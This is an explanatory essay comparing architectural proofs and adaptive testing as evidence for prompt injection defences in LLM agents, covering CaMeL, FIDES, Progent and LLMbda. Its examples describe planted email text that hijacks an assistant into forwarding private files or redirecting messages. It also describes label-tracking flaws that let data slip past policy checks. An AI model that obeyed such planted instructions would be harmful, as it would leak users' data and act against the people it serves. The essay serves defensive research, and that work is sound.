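# Architectural arguments and adaptive testing for LLM agent defences: what each can establish

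## Prompt injection and two ways to judge a defence

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model will process, and the model follows them even though they did not come from its user. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack in 2022. It has become more serious since then because developers now connect models to mailboxes, bank accounts and file stores, where following the wrong instruction can leak a record or move money.

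Researchers and companies have proposed many defences and support them in two ways. Some argue from the design of the system that a certain class of attack cannot work. Others attack the defended system and report how often the attacks succeed. Comparing the two requires knowing how LLM agents run and where the attacker's text gets in.

### How an agent works

Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an LLM agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function that the developer makes available to the model, such as one that searches a mailbox or sends a message. Anthropic's developer documentation, in *How tool use works*, explains that the model can only request a tool's use, by emitting a structured tool call that names the tool and gives its arguments. Ordinary code runs the tool and adds the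 result to the conversation. The model then continues with either another tool call or a final answer.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, a paper on training agents to resist injection, write this loop down formally. In slightly simplified notation, the model has before it at step t the context

Hₜ = (s, u, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

where s is the developer's standing instruction (the system prompt), u is the user's task, each a is an action of the model, and each o is the observation, usually a tool result, that came back. The model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the whole of Hₜ.

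Suppose that a user asks her email assistant to summarise the day's unread messages and answer anyone who wants to move a meeting. The assistant can also open her cloud drive. Its first tool call fetches five messages. Four are ordinary, but the fifth, from a stranger, contains a plausible question about a meeting, followed by a request that the assistant forward the files in the user's private folder to an outside address. That request is now part of o₁, and so part of H₂ and every later context. If the model's next actions are to search the folder and send a message with the files attached, the code runs both, because both are well-formed calls to tools the assistant has. The user still gets her summary and may not notice that her files were sent.

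This is indirect prompt injection. The attacker has no access to the model and instead plants the instruction in content that the agent reads while working for an honest user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* and foresaw attacks on personal assistants that read planted instructions in email, gather private data and send it out. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker, and the model can respond by refusing. Refusing would not help the email user. As He and colleagues point out, the agent has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the text around it, which in her case includes a question about a meeting.

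Prompt injection works because the system prompt, the user's request and the stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers put separators between the parts, but *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, notes that the model still processes the whole as a single text, in which untrusted passages can imitate trusted ones. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which fixes the structure of the command before the user's text goes in, so the database can never interpret that text as an instruction. An LLM has no corresponding place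 for a barrier, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever find a complete cure for prompt injection.

The wording of a passage also does not settle whether it is an attack. If the request to forward the user's files had come from the user, the assistant should have complied. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) bases its definitions on the observation that the same words can be a legitimate task or a breach, depending on who gave them, with what authority, and for what purpose. The framework also covers prompts inside documents and emails that an agent should follow because an authorised person put them there. A filter that looks only for text resembling a command will therefore block some legitimate tasks.

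### Two families of defence

One family of defences is meant to make the model behave well when its input contains planted text. The simplest change the prompt, either by putting markers around tool results and telling the model to ignore instructions between them, or by repeating the user's request after every tool result. Others train the model further (fine-tuning) on examples in which the correct continuation ignores an injection. Detectors are separate models that classify each tool result and stop the agent when they find something suspicious. All of these defences depend on how a model responds to text that the attacker wrote. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) calls them in-band defences because they work inside the channel that carries the attack.

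The other family, which they call out-of-band, restricts what the agent can do whatever the model outputs. The natural place to apply this restriction is between a proposed tool call and its execution. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, calls this gap the chokepoint, since code there can veto an action no matter what the model has come to treat as its task. In a simple variant, the model picks the tools that the request requires before the agent opens any mail, and the agent loses the rest until the task ends. If the user had wanted only a summary, the assistant would keep the tool for reading mail and lose the one for sending it, so no file would leave the drive even if the model fully accepted the planted request.

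But her request includes replies, so the agent has to keep the sending tool. Protecting her then requires a finer rule that checks the arguments of each call and, for example, blocks attachments to any address outside her contacts. David C recommends deterministic safeguards like this and passes on the rule of thumb that when an LLM processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Research systems such as CaMeL, which Willison (2025) discusses in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, organise the whole agent around such rules.

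The division between the families depends on whether the attacker's text can influence the defence's decision, and it does not exactly follow the boundaries between software components. Some developers place a second LLM at the chokepoint to judge whether each call fits the user's request. Shaw groups this judge with the other chokepoint defences, and by position it belongs there. But its verdict is also a model's output, and the attacker's text may sway it if that text can reach the model, directly or through the call's arguments. The tool-withholding defence also uses a model, to choose the tools, but it does so before any untrusted text enters the context. The choice may be poor, but the stranger's email did not influence it. This is the distinction that matters for judging evidence, because an argument from design needs at least one step whose outcome the attacker's text cannot influence.

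### AgentDojo, attack success and utility

Most tests of either family use simulated environments, usually AgentDojo. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced four settings: an office suite with email, calendar and cloud drive, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, which are an attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The office suite originally had 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which made 240 pairs, and the four settings together had 629 pairs. The collection has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), which compares 13 models,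 also used AgentDojo as its main test environment.

In each trial, the attack text fills a placeholder where an outsider could realistically have written something, such as the body of an email. After the agent runs, fixed code inspects the state of the environment to see whether the bill was paid and whether money reached the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred these checks to an LLM judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

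The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is carried out. If Φ(τ) is 1 when run τ achieves that goal and 0 when it does not, then over N attacked runs

ASR = (Φ(τ₁) + … + Φ(τ_N)) / N.

An attacker who can try several texts on each case needs only one to work, so a reported attack success rate (ASR) should include the number of attempts. ASR@k is the rate with k attempts per case.

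The check behind Φ has to examine a tool call's arguments as well as the tool's name. The email assistant sends replies as part of its normal work, so a scorer that records a successful attack whenever the agent calls the sending tool would count a harmless reply about a meeting as a breach. The two differ only in their recipient and attachments. Shaw scored the same 258 recorded attack runs both ways and found an ASR of 21.7% when judging by tool name and 1.2% when judging by the call's arguments.

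An assistant can achieve a low ASR by never opening the mail, so AgentDojo also measures utility, the share of legitimate user tasks that the agent completes. Benign utility is measured with no attack present, and utility under attack is measured with injections in place. Definitions of utility under attack differ. Debenedetti and colleagues count a task only if the agent solves it without adversarial side effects, whereas He and colleagues count any attacked run in which the user's task gets done. A run in which the assistant writes a good summary and answers the right people but also leaks the private folder therefore counts only under the second definition.

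### Static and adaptive tests

AgentDojo comes with ready-made attack texts. A test is static if it uses only such texts, chosen without regard to the defence under study. Debenedetti and colleagues also designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks, because they considered it very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack but is still not robust.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack to defeat the particular defence. Suppose the developer of the email assistant repeats the user's request after every tool result. The texts in a static test are not written with this repetition in mind. An adaptive attacker might learn of the repetition and write a message to get around it, or might send many versions, observe what the assistant does with each, and revise the most promising.

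The literature uses "adaptive" for two different abilities, a confusion that He and colleagues trace to a difference between fields. Machine-learning papers tend to call attackers adaptive if they know the defence, while security papers tend to use the word for attackers who refine the attack by interacting with the target. He and colleagues propose calling the first kind "defense-adaptive" and the second "iterative-adaptive". Researchers also disagree somewhat about how much adaptation an attack needs to count as adaptive. He and colleagues class TAP, a general-purpose search method in which one LLM keeps rewriting the attack text in light of earlier results, as iterative-adaptive. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, list TAP among generic attacks that they do not regard as adaptive when run on a small budget. A claim that a defence withstood "adaptive attacks"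 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the attackers knew, what feedback they had and how long they kept trying.

Kerckhoffs's principle, a long-standing convention in security engineering, holds that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. It goes back to an 1883 work by the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. Applied to agents, it means defenders should assume that the attacker knows the design of the defence. This is a practical assumption because developers publish their designs, employees move on, attackers can buy and probe products, and a defence that works only while its design is secret may stop working without anyone noticing.

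He and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the agent's architecture, input format and defence mechanism but cannot alter the system prompt, the user's task or the model's weights. Narisetty and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker cannot alter the enforcement layer. Under these assumptions, the stranger in the email example may know exactly which rule governs attachments but can only write email. He and colleagues also assume that the attacker can watch how the agent reacts and try again, which does not follow from Kerckhoffs's principle. Nasr and colleagues grant the attacker ample computing power as well, because they are testing whether a defence works rather than how hard it is to break.

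### Every input, or the inputs tried

With these terms the difference between the two kinds of evidence can be put exactly. Let X be the set of all texts that the stranger could put into the email, and let B(x) mean that text x brings about a specified bad outcome, here that files from the private folder reach an outside address. An architectural argument has the form:

If premises P₁, …, Pₙ hold, then B(x) is false for every x in X.

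One premise might be that every outgoing message passes through the rule on attachments, and another that nobody except the user can edit her contacts. The argument shows that the outcome does not depend on x, so it covers even texts that nobody has thought of yet. Cryptographers similarly define security against every attacker within a stated limit on computation. But the conclusion holds only for systems that satisfy the premises, and only for the outcome B, so it does not cover a planted text that makes the assistant write a false summary.

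A test instead establishes that attackers tried x₁, …, xₘ and that B occurred in k of the trials. A single success refutes the claim that no text works. If someone had a valid argument for that claim, the success also shows that at least one premise was false of the system tested. Failures don't prove the claim, because the attackers tried only m texts from a practically unlimited set. If the model's output is partly random, even a text that failed once may work on another run.

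Much of science generalises from finite samples, so the fact that m is finite is only part of the difficulty. A pollster can generalise because the choice of respondents does not depend on their answers, whereas attackers choose x for its effect. Willison notes that a detector trained on earlier injections may score 99% at detecting new ones, but an adversary's job is to find the 1% that get through. For the same reason, Narisetty and colleagues object to reading a static score, which measures resistance to a known set of attacks, as resistance to attackers. How much evidence a run of failed attacks provides depends on how the testers obtained x₁ to xₘ and how their search compares with a real attacker's.

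## What an architectural argument proves

If G(x) is the statement that the guaranteed property holds when the attacker's text is x, an architectural argument has the form

(P₁ and P₂ and … and Pₙ) ⟹ for every x in X, G(x).

"For every x" sounds like an enormous claim. What usually makes it provable is that the system takes some decision without using x at all. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, put this in symbols. They split what an agent has before it into a trusted part T, such as the system prompt and the user's task, an untrusted part U, such as emails and web pages, and the history I of what the agent has done so far. An undefended agent chooses its action as

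A = π(T, U, I),

where π stands for the model. If the component that holds the tools never sees untrusted content, its choice becomes

A = π(T, ∅, I).

U no longer appears on the right-hand side, so no change to U can change A. This assumes that the history I contains nothing that came from U, which the notation doesn't show. If a developer lets even one email subject line into the history, the action depends on the attacker again, though a diagram of the system would look the same.

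Splitting an agent in two does not by itself supply an architectural argument. In the system that Hu and colleagues propose, an Explore Agent reads the untrusted content U and passes short hints H to a Safe Agent, which holds the tools and chooses A = π(T, H, I). Because H comes from U, the attacker's text can still reach the decision. The system's security rests on their assumption that short injections rarely succeed against the strongest current models, and they add a detector to screen the hints. The assumption may well be right, but only tests can support it.

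### Parts from older computer security

Most of the designs below reuse ideas from the 1970s, and Narisetty and colleagues use those ideas to compare the designs. One of these ideas is the reference monitor, a component that checks access against a policy. J. P. Anderson described it in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. It must check every access, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify.

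An email assistant's monitor belongs at a point that all outgoing messages must pass through. It does not run every time if messages can also leave by another route, such as a calendar tool that emails invitations. It does not resist tampering if the sender of an email can edit the list of approved contacts. An LLM used as the monitor fails the last requirement, verifiability, because nobody can check what it will decide on every input.

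Least privilege, one of the principles Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975, means giving each component only the rights its task requires. The defence that removes the sending tool from an assistant with nothing to send applies this principle.

The 1977 Biba model protects data against improper modification with two rules. A program that reads data of lower integrity than its own drops to that lower level, and no program may write to anything above its level. When an agent reads a stranger's email, it drops to the stranger's level and can no longer authorise a transfer from the user's account. This is a formal counterpart to David C's rule of thumb about privileges. Both rules are necessary because the first only lowers the agent's level, and the second uses that level to block the transfer. The agent can regain its level only through endorsement, a deliberate step that lets untrusted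 data count as trusted.

Information-flow control attaches labels to pieces of data and combines the labels when a program combines the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for agents. An integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything computed from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. A confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev another, then only Ben and Carla may read a text that draws on both. It is hard to tell which parts of an LLM's context affected its output, so the safe course is to give the output the combined label of everything in the context.

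### The dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL

Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommends assuming that once a model has read an attacker's text, the attacker controls all of its later output, including its tool calls. The dual-LLM pattern, which he proposed in 2023, gives such a model no access to tools.

In this pattern, a privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted content. A quarantined model processes the untrusted content and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary code, stores the quarantined model's output under a name such as $email-summary-1 and passes only the name to the privileged model. The privileged model can then output an instruction to show $email-summary-1 to the user, and the controller fills in the text.

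The guarantee is control-flow integrity, meaning that untrusted content cannot change which actions the agent plans, their order, or their conditions. This assumes that the quarantined model has no route to a tool, the controller never passes the stored text to the privileged model, and the user's request contains no text from an attacker.

Control-flow integrity does not protect the values the actions use. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans to look up the address and send the document there, and nothing in the notes can alter that plan. But the quarantined model has to find the address, and planted text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows the plan exactly and sends the document to the wrong person. Willison credits CaMeL's developers with pointing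 out this flaw in his design. The flaw disappears when the address is part of the plan. If the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to her boss, and the plan already contains the boss's address, a poisoned calendar entry can corrupt the body of the message but cannot redirect it.

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, adds a check on values. A privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python before the system reads any untrusted data. In Willison's example, a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in her last email and remind him of a meeting. The program fetches the email, has a quarantined model extract an address from it, and sends a fixed subject and body to that address.

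A custom interpreter then runs the program and records where each value came from. The email is untrusted, so the address extracted from it is untrusted too. When the program reaches the sending step, the interpreter checks the recorded origins against a policy. Here the policy always allows fetching mail, but allows sending only to a trusted recipient. If the address isn't already trusted under the user's policies, the system can ask her to approve the message.

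CaMeL combines control-flow integrity with a guarantee that no value reaches a tool in violation of the policy. This data guarantee depends on further premises: the interpreter has to carry labels through every operation, the policies have to cover every tool that could do harm, and users have to judge approval requests carefully. Willison doubts the last premise, since people who receive many such requests tend to start approving everything.

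The protection also depends on which program the model writes. A program can contain conditions, so untrusted data may determine which branch runs, although it cannot add a branch. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found an extreme case when they reran CaMeL with its policy checks switched off. The planner was asked to follow the instructions in a file, and it wrote a program with a branch for each tool. Whoever wrote the file could then choose among the tools, although the program never changed. With such a plan, only the label checks can provide protection.

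### FIDES and Progent

FIDES, the system of Costa and colleagues, lets the model choose one tool call at a time, rather than requiring a complete plan in advance, and checks labels before executing each call. Its policy for consequential actions allows a call only if the choice of tool and all of the arguments are labelled trusted. Its confidentiality policy allows information to be sent only if everyone who can read the channel is permitted to read that information. On its own, the confidentiality policy would limit where data could go but would not stop an injection from steering the agent.

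In a plain agent loop, these rules would soon block nearly everything. Once the agent had read one untrusted email, its whole conversation would be untrusted, and so would every later call. To prevent this, when a tool result contains a field whose label would raise the conversation's label, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a later tool without seeing its contents. It can also have a quarantined model process the contents, so FIDES can summarise three emails and post the summary to Slack without the main model seeing the emails. A policy for this task might require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message body.

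Hiding works when the same sequence of calls is right whatever the data contain, which Costa and colleagues call data independence. A request to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app lacks this property because the agent has to know what the tasks are. For such cases, FIDES can let the quarantined model return an answer of a restricted type, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer gives the attacker at most one bit of influence over what the main model does next, which a policy may allow. A free-text answer has no such limit and stays untrusted.

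Under the policy for consequential actions, FIDES guarantees that any call that executes was chosen in a trusted context, except for calls the policy explicitly allows. The guarantee assumes that tools label their results correctly, that the developer has identified the consequential tools, and that the system prompt, tool descriptions and user messages are trustworthy. Costa and colleagues also treat replies to the user as inconsequential and do not check them. The argument depends on the policy check. With it switched off, every planner they tested on AgentDojo, including FIDES, allowed practical injections.

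Progent takes a simpler approach, based on least privilege. Narisetty and colleagues describe it as a set of symbolic rules over tool calls. Code checks each proposed call's name and arguments and refuses any call the rules do not permit. Because Progent needs only the calls, it can run as a proxy in front of an existing agent without changes to the agent's internals.

Progent guarantees that every executed call satisfies the rules in force at that moment. This is weaker than control-flow integrity. Progent does not record where an argument came from, so a model that has read the stranger's email can still choose among all the permitted calls. If the rules allow payments of up to 100 dollars to any account, the attacker could choose the account.

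A model also writes part of the policy and can update it after seeing tool results. In the default configuration, which Narisetty and colleagues tested, an update can permit additional calls. The check of each call against the rules is still deterministic, but the rules may now depend on x. If the first set of rules, R₀, were written before any untrusted text arrived, and updates could only remove permissions, the agent could not make a call outside R₀, whatever x was. Without that restriction, whether x can widen the rules depends on how the policy-writing model responds to attacks, which has to be tested.

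### Noninterference

Control-flow integrity concerns plans. Noninterference is a more general property that can cover any output of a system. Let F(t, x) be the result of running the system on trusted inputs t and untrusted inputs x, and let out(·) pick out the parts of the result labelled trusted. In a deterministic system, noninterference means that

for all t, x and x′: out(F(t, x)) = out(F(t, x′)).

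In words, changing the untrusted inputs does not change the trusted outputs. The same formula expresses confidentiality if x stands for secrets and out(·) for what the public can see. An LLM's output is partly random, so for agents the condition is that every possible trusted output must be as likely under x as under x′. The model can still make mistakes. If it misreads the user's request and plans a wrong payment in one run out of a hundred, noninterference implies only that the attacker cannot raise that rate.

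Garby and colleagues prove a version of this property for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which every program consists of functions, with operations to prompt a model, copy a conversation and clear it. A program can quarantine a model by copying the conversation, clearing the copy and prompting the model there. Every value carries a label, and so do the conversation and the current point in the program. This last label records which data influenced the decision to reach that point.

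The label on the program point helps catch implicit flows, which are leaks that don't copy any secret data. For example, a program might email the word "rich" to an outsider only if the user's bank balance exceeds a threshold. The word is a constant, but the outsider can infer from the email that the balance is above the threshold. Because the program reached the sending step by testing secret data, the step itself is labelled secret, and a check can block it.

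Checks like this introduce a complication. When one fails, the run stops, and whether it fails may depend on the data that the system is protecting. Garby and colleagues therefore prove a termination-insensitive property, in which the attacker's text may affect whether a run finishes but otherwise leaves the trusted outputs alone. Let μ(q) be the probability that a run on x finishes with visible result q, and ν(q) the same for x′. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, the remainder being the probability that the run does not finish. The condition is that some ω exists with

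μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, and Σ ω(q) ≤ 1.

Suppose that, with a harmless email, an agent sends the right reminder with probability 0.90, sends a wrong one through its own error with probability 0.05, and stops with probability 0.05. A hostile email might change these figures to 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85. The condition allows this, because ω can be 0.90 for the right reminder and 0.05 for the wrong one. It would also allow an email that raised the probability of the wrong reminder to 0.10, since ω would then total exactly 1, but not one that raised it to 0.30, since ω would then have to total at least 1.20. So the attacker can make the agent stop far more often, but can raise the probability of the wrong reminder by at most 0.05, the probability that the agent stops when the email is harmless.

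Making the agent stop can also harm the user. With the hostile email that stops 85% of runs, the share of wrong reminders among the runs that finish rises from about 5% to 33%. A developer who restarted the agent until it finished would expose the user to that higher rate. If a program always finishes, this can't happen, because the two distributions have to be equal.

Garby and colleagues prove this by constructing ω. They define an altered way of running programs, in which any computation that touches data the observer cannot see immediately returns an empty value. Altered runs are unaffected by the differences between x and x′, so they yield the same distribution for both. Each visible result also occurs at least as often in altered runs as in real ones, so this distribution can serve as ω.

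They carried out the proof in Lean, a proof assistant that checks each step mechanically. The theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that have a model generate code and then run it. They also proved that the interpreter, the program that calls the LLM, produces the outcomes the theory describes if the model's responses are samples from fixed distributions. The proof therefore covers the software that runs as well as an idealised model of it, although the network call to the LLM is outside the verified code.

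Noninterference in this form forbids some things users want. For example, a user may want an agent to read an incoming email, classify it as billing or support, and put that category in the subject line of its reply. This violates noninterference because the untrusted email influences the reply. LLMbda has an explicit endorsement operation for such cases. If the program restricts the category to n possible values, an attacker who controls the email can choose among them, which gives the attacker at most log₂ n bits of influence, or 3 bits for eight categories.

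A program that endorses untrusted data gives up noninterference for integrity to that extent. Garby and colleagues prove in a second theorem that this loss does not extend to confidentiality. Whatever untrusted text the attacker chooses and whatever the program endorses, secrets can influence public outputs only through whether the run finishes. They have no comparable theorem about integrity for programs that endorse data. Integrity then depends on who decided to endorse what, and both successful attacks in their benchmark passed through an endorsement.

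### How strong the theorems are

| | CaMeL | FIDES | LLMbda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | none for the whole system | explicit secrecy | termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference |
| Programs covered | – | one agent loop, with any tools | every program in the language, including generated code |
| Implicit flows | tracked, with known leaks | outside the theorem | covered, except through whether a run finishes |
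| View of the LLM | – | deterministic function | source of random responses |

CaMeL can run almost any program that its planner writes, but nobody has proved that its interpreter tracks labels correctly for every such program. Garby and colleagues found programs that leak, and they report that CaMeL's developers list formalisation as future work. The argument for CaMeL therefore rests on its design and on how carefully its developers wrote the interpreter.

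Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES satisfies a weaker property, explicit secrecy. Each path the agent takes through its tools defines a function g from the data before to the data after. Explicit secrecy requires that if two sets of data d₁ and d₂ agree on everything public, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) do as well. Because the condition fixes g, it ignores what an observer can learn from which path the agent took. In the bank balance example, the agent would satisfy explicit secrecy even though the outsider learns that the balance exceeds the threshold. Costa and colleagues state plainly that their result is not a noninterference theorem, although Garby and colleagues at one point call it one.

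They chose the weaker property because they thought full noninterference would, in practice, forbid an agent that had read anything secret from calling tools with public effects. LLMbda only partly answers this objection. Its programs can isolate a computation in a separate conversation, which lets it track a secret's influence more finely. But it also blocks runs that FIDES would allow, and its agent depends on endorsement for some ordinary tasks, such as paying the bill in a file. The disagreement is over whether to prefer a weaker property that holds throughout or a stronger one with marked exceptions. Marking the exceptions helps an auditor, who can find every endorsement in the code.

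The stronger theorem does not necessarily mean a safer product. Garby and colleagues assume that all data sources and tools are functions inside the LLMbda program, whereas real ones are external services that may behave differently. The theorem also depends on the developer labelling the sources correctly and putting checks wherever data are sent to a sensitive destination. Lean can verify what follows from these premises, but not whether a given mail server satisfies them.

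### The email example without a test

Garby and colleagues applied this reasoning to an email task. The user wants to remind somebody of a meeting, and the details are in a stored email from Bob. In one version, an attacker has added a postscript asking for a cancellation instead. An ordinary tool-calling agent sent the reminder when the email was clean and the cancellation when it included the postscript.

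In the protected design, the model writes a function before the system opens any mail. The function it wrote contained the reminder's subject and body as fixed strings. It used a quarantined model only to find the sender's address, then called a sending tool that rejects any message whose subject or body is labelled untrusted. With the same hostile email, the agent sent the correct reminder.

As a test, this would be weak evidence because it used only one attack text and the models differed. The unprotected agent fell for the attack with GPT-4o, while GPT-5.2 wrote the protected function. The proof rules out the cancellation and any other message worded by the attacker. The subject and body passed the check as trusted, so by noninterference no change to the email can influence what they contain.

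It does not rule out that an attacker could divert the reminder to another address. The address came from the untrusted email and is labelled untrusted, but this sending tool does not check the label. The policy that Willison describes for CaMeL does the reverse, requiring a trusted recipient but placing no condition on the body. Both designs have a sound argument, but an evaluator who knew only that each was "secure by design" could not tell which of the two attacks each still allowed.

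The same analysis applies to the assistant that summarises the day's mail and answers people who want to move a meeting. A program for her request could fetch the unread messages, have a quarantined model summarise each one and judge whether its sender wants to move a meeting, and send a prepared reply when the answer is yes. No step opens the cloud drive, so the stranger's request to forward the private folder fails however it is worded.

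Better wording cannot help an attacker add a step to the program, because the planner wrote it from the user's request alone. A more persuasive email, or one refined automatically over thousands of attempts, may gain complete control of the quarantined model, but that model can return only a summary and a yes or no. The attacker could still use these outputs to mislead the user about what the email contained, or to obtain a reply that nobody should have sent. Against a detector, any improvement in wording could help the attacker, because the detector's verdict depends on the wording.

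The exclusion would have been weaker if she had asked the assistant to send people whatever files they request. The program would then have opened the drive and attached files as part of its normal work, and only label checks could have kept the stranger from getting files in the private folder. Garby and colleagues make this distinction for the banking part of AgentDojo. In 97 of its 144 pairs of user task and attack, the attack requires a tool call or file read that would not appear in a program written for the user's task. Planning before reading generally defeats these attacks without labels. In the other 47, the planned program could carry out the attack, so these are the pairs that test the policy checks.

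### What an evaluator no longer has to enumerate

If the premises hold, the guarantee covers every attack text, whatever its wording, language, length or hidden formatting, so nobody needs to search for one that breaks it. Making more attempts doesn't help an attacker either, apart from what they can gain by making runs stop, because none of the texts they try can affect a decision.

The theorem for LLMbda programs without endorsement makes no assumption about what the model outputs, so it still holds if a developer replaces the model or an attacker controls the planner completely. The code that such a planner writes can act only through the tool library, whose checks still apply. A new model may complete fewer tasks or make more mistakes of its own, which the developer would need to measure, but the developer would not need to re-examine whether untrusted text can get past those checks.

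If a design lets through only values of a restricted type, an evaluator can check the possible values instead of the texts behind them. An attacker who controls one yes-or-no answer from a quarantined model can steer the agent in only two ways, and the evaluator can check whether both are acceptable. Ten such answers in sequence allow up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which a program could still check. Free text allows too many possibilities to check, so the evaluator can only test a sample.

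That leaves a finite list of facts about the system: every data source and its label, every tool through which data can leave or an action can take effect, the rule at each of those tools, every endorsement, and any path around the checks. The list may be long for a large product, but an attacker cannot add to it by writing another email.

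## Failures where a premise is false

If a real system violates a premise of the argument for its design, the argument no longer gives any reason to expect attacks to fail. They may still fail, because an attacker has to find the gap and the model has to act on the planted text. Researchers have found false premises in several of the designs described above, often where code that tracks labels interacts with code that doesn't.

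### Complete tracking

CaMeL's guarantee about data assumes that its interpreter labels every value correctly. Garby and colleagues describe a variant of the bank balance leak in which the interpreter gets a label wrong. CaMeL blocks the simple version of that leak, but the variant splits the test in two. It starts with two public variables, tmp and rich, both set to True, and then takes three steps.

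| Step | Balance above the threshold | Balance at or below it |
|---|---|---|
| If the balance is above the threshold, set tmp to False | tmp = False, secret | skipped, so tmp = True, public |
| If tmp is True, set rich to False | skipped, so rich = True, public | rich = False, public |
| If rich is True, email the outsider | email goes out | no email |

In both runs, rich ends up with a public label and a value that reveals whether the balance is above the threshold. The interpreter therefore treats the last test as public and allows the email to be sent. The error happens at the second step of the high-balance run, where the program leaves rich unchanged because tmp is False. The value of tmp is secret, so rich should become secret too, but CaMeL raises a variable's label only when it executes an assignment, and this run skips the assignment.

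The flaw is older than language models. Garby and colleagues trace it to a 1974 paper by J. S. Fenton, which Dorothy Denning rewrote as conventional code in 1976. They note that others rediscovered the flaw decades later.

The same pattern defeats integrity labels. If the first step tests something in a stranger's email instead of the balance, the stranger can decide the value of a variable that the interpreter labels as trusted. The stranger can't insert these steps into the planner's program, but the planner could produce them by accident, since programmers often set a default value and override it later.

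AgentDojo did not expose this flaw. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policy checks on, and the attacker failed in all 588 attacked runs that they scored. So a static test can return a perfect result even when the argument for a system's security has a false premise.

The standard repair is the no-high-upgrade rule, which Thomas Austin and Cormac Flanagan introduced in 2009. It stops a program that tries to change something public after branching on a secret. In the example, the run with the high balance would stop at the first step, and the outsider would get no email in either case. LLMbda applies this rule to the conversation history. Someone who can see whether the run finished still learns one bit, whether the balance was high, but termination-insensitive noninterference allows that.

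A single one-bit leak may be tolerable, but CaMeL can leak repeatedly because its interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that tracks no labels. When a program fails, the loop has the planner write another and runs it. Whether the policy blocks a program can depend on a secret, and the result is visible to the loop each time. Garby and colleagues point out that an adaptive driver could rerun the leaking program on successive parts of the secret until it had recovered the whole secret.

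The loop also weakens the separation that protects the planner. The planner uses error messages from a failed attempt to write the next program. Those messages can depend on untrusted data, yet every attempt starts with clean labels. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this and censor the messages, but Garby and colleagues consider the censoring a mitigation without a formal guarantee.

Their own agent, RANDORI, tests each draft program against simulated tools, whose outputs can safely count as trusted, and repairs the program until it works there. It then runs the program on the user's real data. Retrying in simulation also avoids repeating a payment because a later step failed. However, the simulated runs do not raise information-flow errors, so a program can pass all of them and still stop when it runs on real data.

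Despite its stricter tracking, RANDORI completed more runs of the banking tasks than CaMeL. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, it completed 36 of 48, compared with 18 for CaMeL with its policies on and 32 with them off. The comparison is imperfect because RANDORI enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and uses endorsement for some tasks.

A machine-checked interpreter removes the untaken-branch flaw for every program in the language. It does not cover code added around it later, so a developer who adds automatic restarts for blocked agents recreates CaMeL's loop. The proof that connects the interpreter to the theory also assumes that the model's responses are independent draws, each depending only on the conversation so far. A model service that stored information between conversations would break this assumption. Text read by a quarantined model could then influence the planner through the service's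 memory, and the interpreter would have no label for that influence.

### Correct labels

Garby and colleagues found another error in CaMeL, which ordinary programs are more likely to trigger. If a program inserts an untrusted value into a string literal, CaMeL treats the resulting string as trusted. Agents often build strings this way, for instance when they put a sender's name in the subject line of a reply. In LLMbda, joining two strings gives the result the combined label of both, and the noninterference theorem rules out this kind of error.

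Proving a theorem about an interpreter does not correct a label that was wrong when the data arrived. Narisetty and colleagues call the assignment of these first labels the trusted base of the approach and find it under-specified in every system they surveyed. Nearly all designs assume that whatever the user types is trustworthy, but Willison noted when he proposed the dual-LLM pattern that an attacker may be able to trick a user into pasting hostile text.

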